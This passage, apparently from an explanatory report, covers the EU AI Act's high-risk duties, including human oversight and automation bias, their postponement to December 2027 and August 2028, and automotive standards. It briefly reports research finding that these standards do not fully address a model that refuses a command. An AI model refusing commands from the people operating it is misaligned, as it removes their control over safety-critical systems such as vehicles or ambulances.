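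The high-risk duties include risk management, logs, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and the oversight rules specifically mention automation bias. These duties were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

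For aircraft, trains and motor vehicles, the Act leaves most requirements to each sector's own legislation. Carmakers also use two technical standards, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, but Feakins and colleagues found that neither yet fully addresses slow responses or a model that refuses a command. They also ask how a company can meet high-risk obligations for a model whose internal workings it can't inspect. An ambulance service that rents its model will have the same difficulty, and should ask the provider for the necessary test records before signing the contract.
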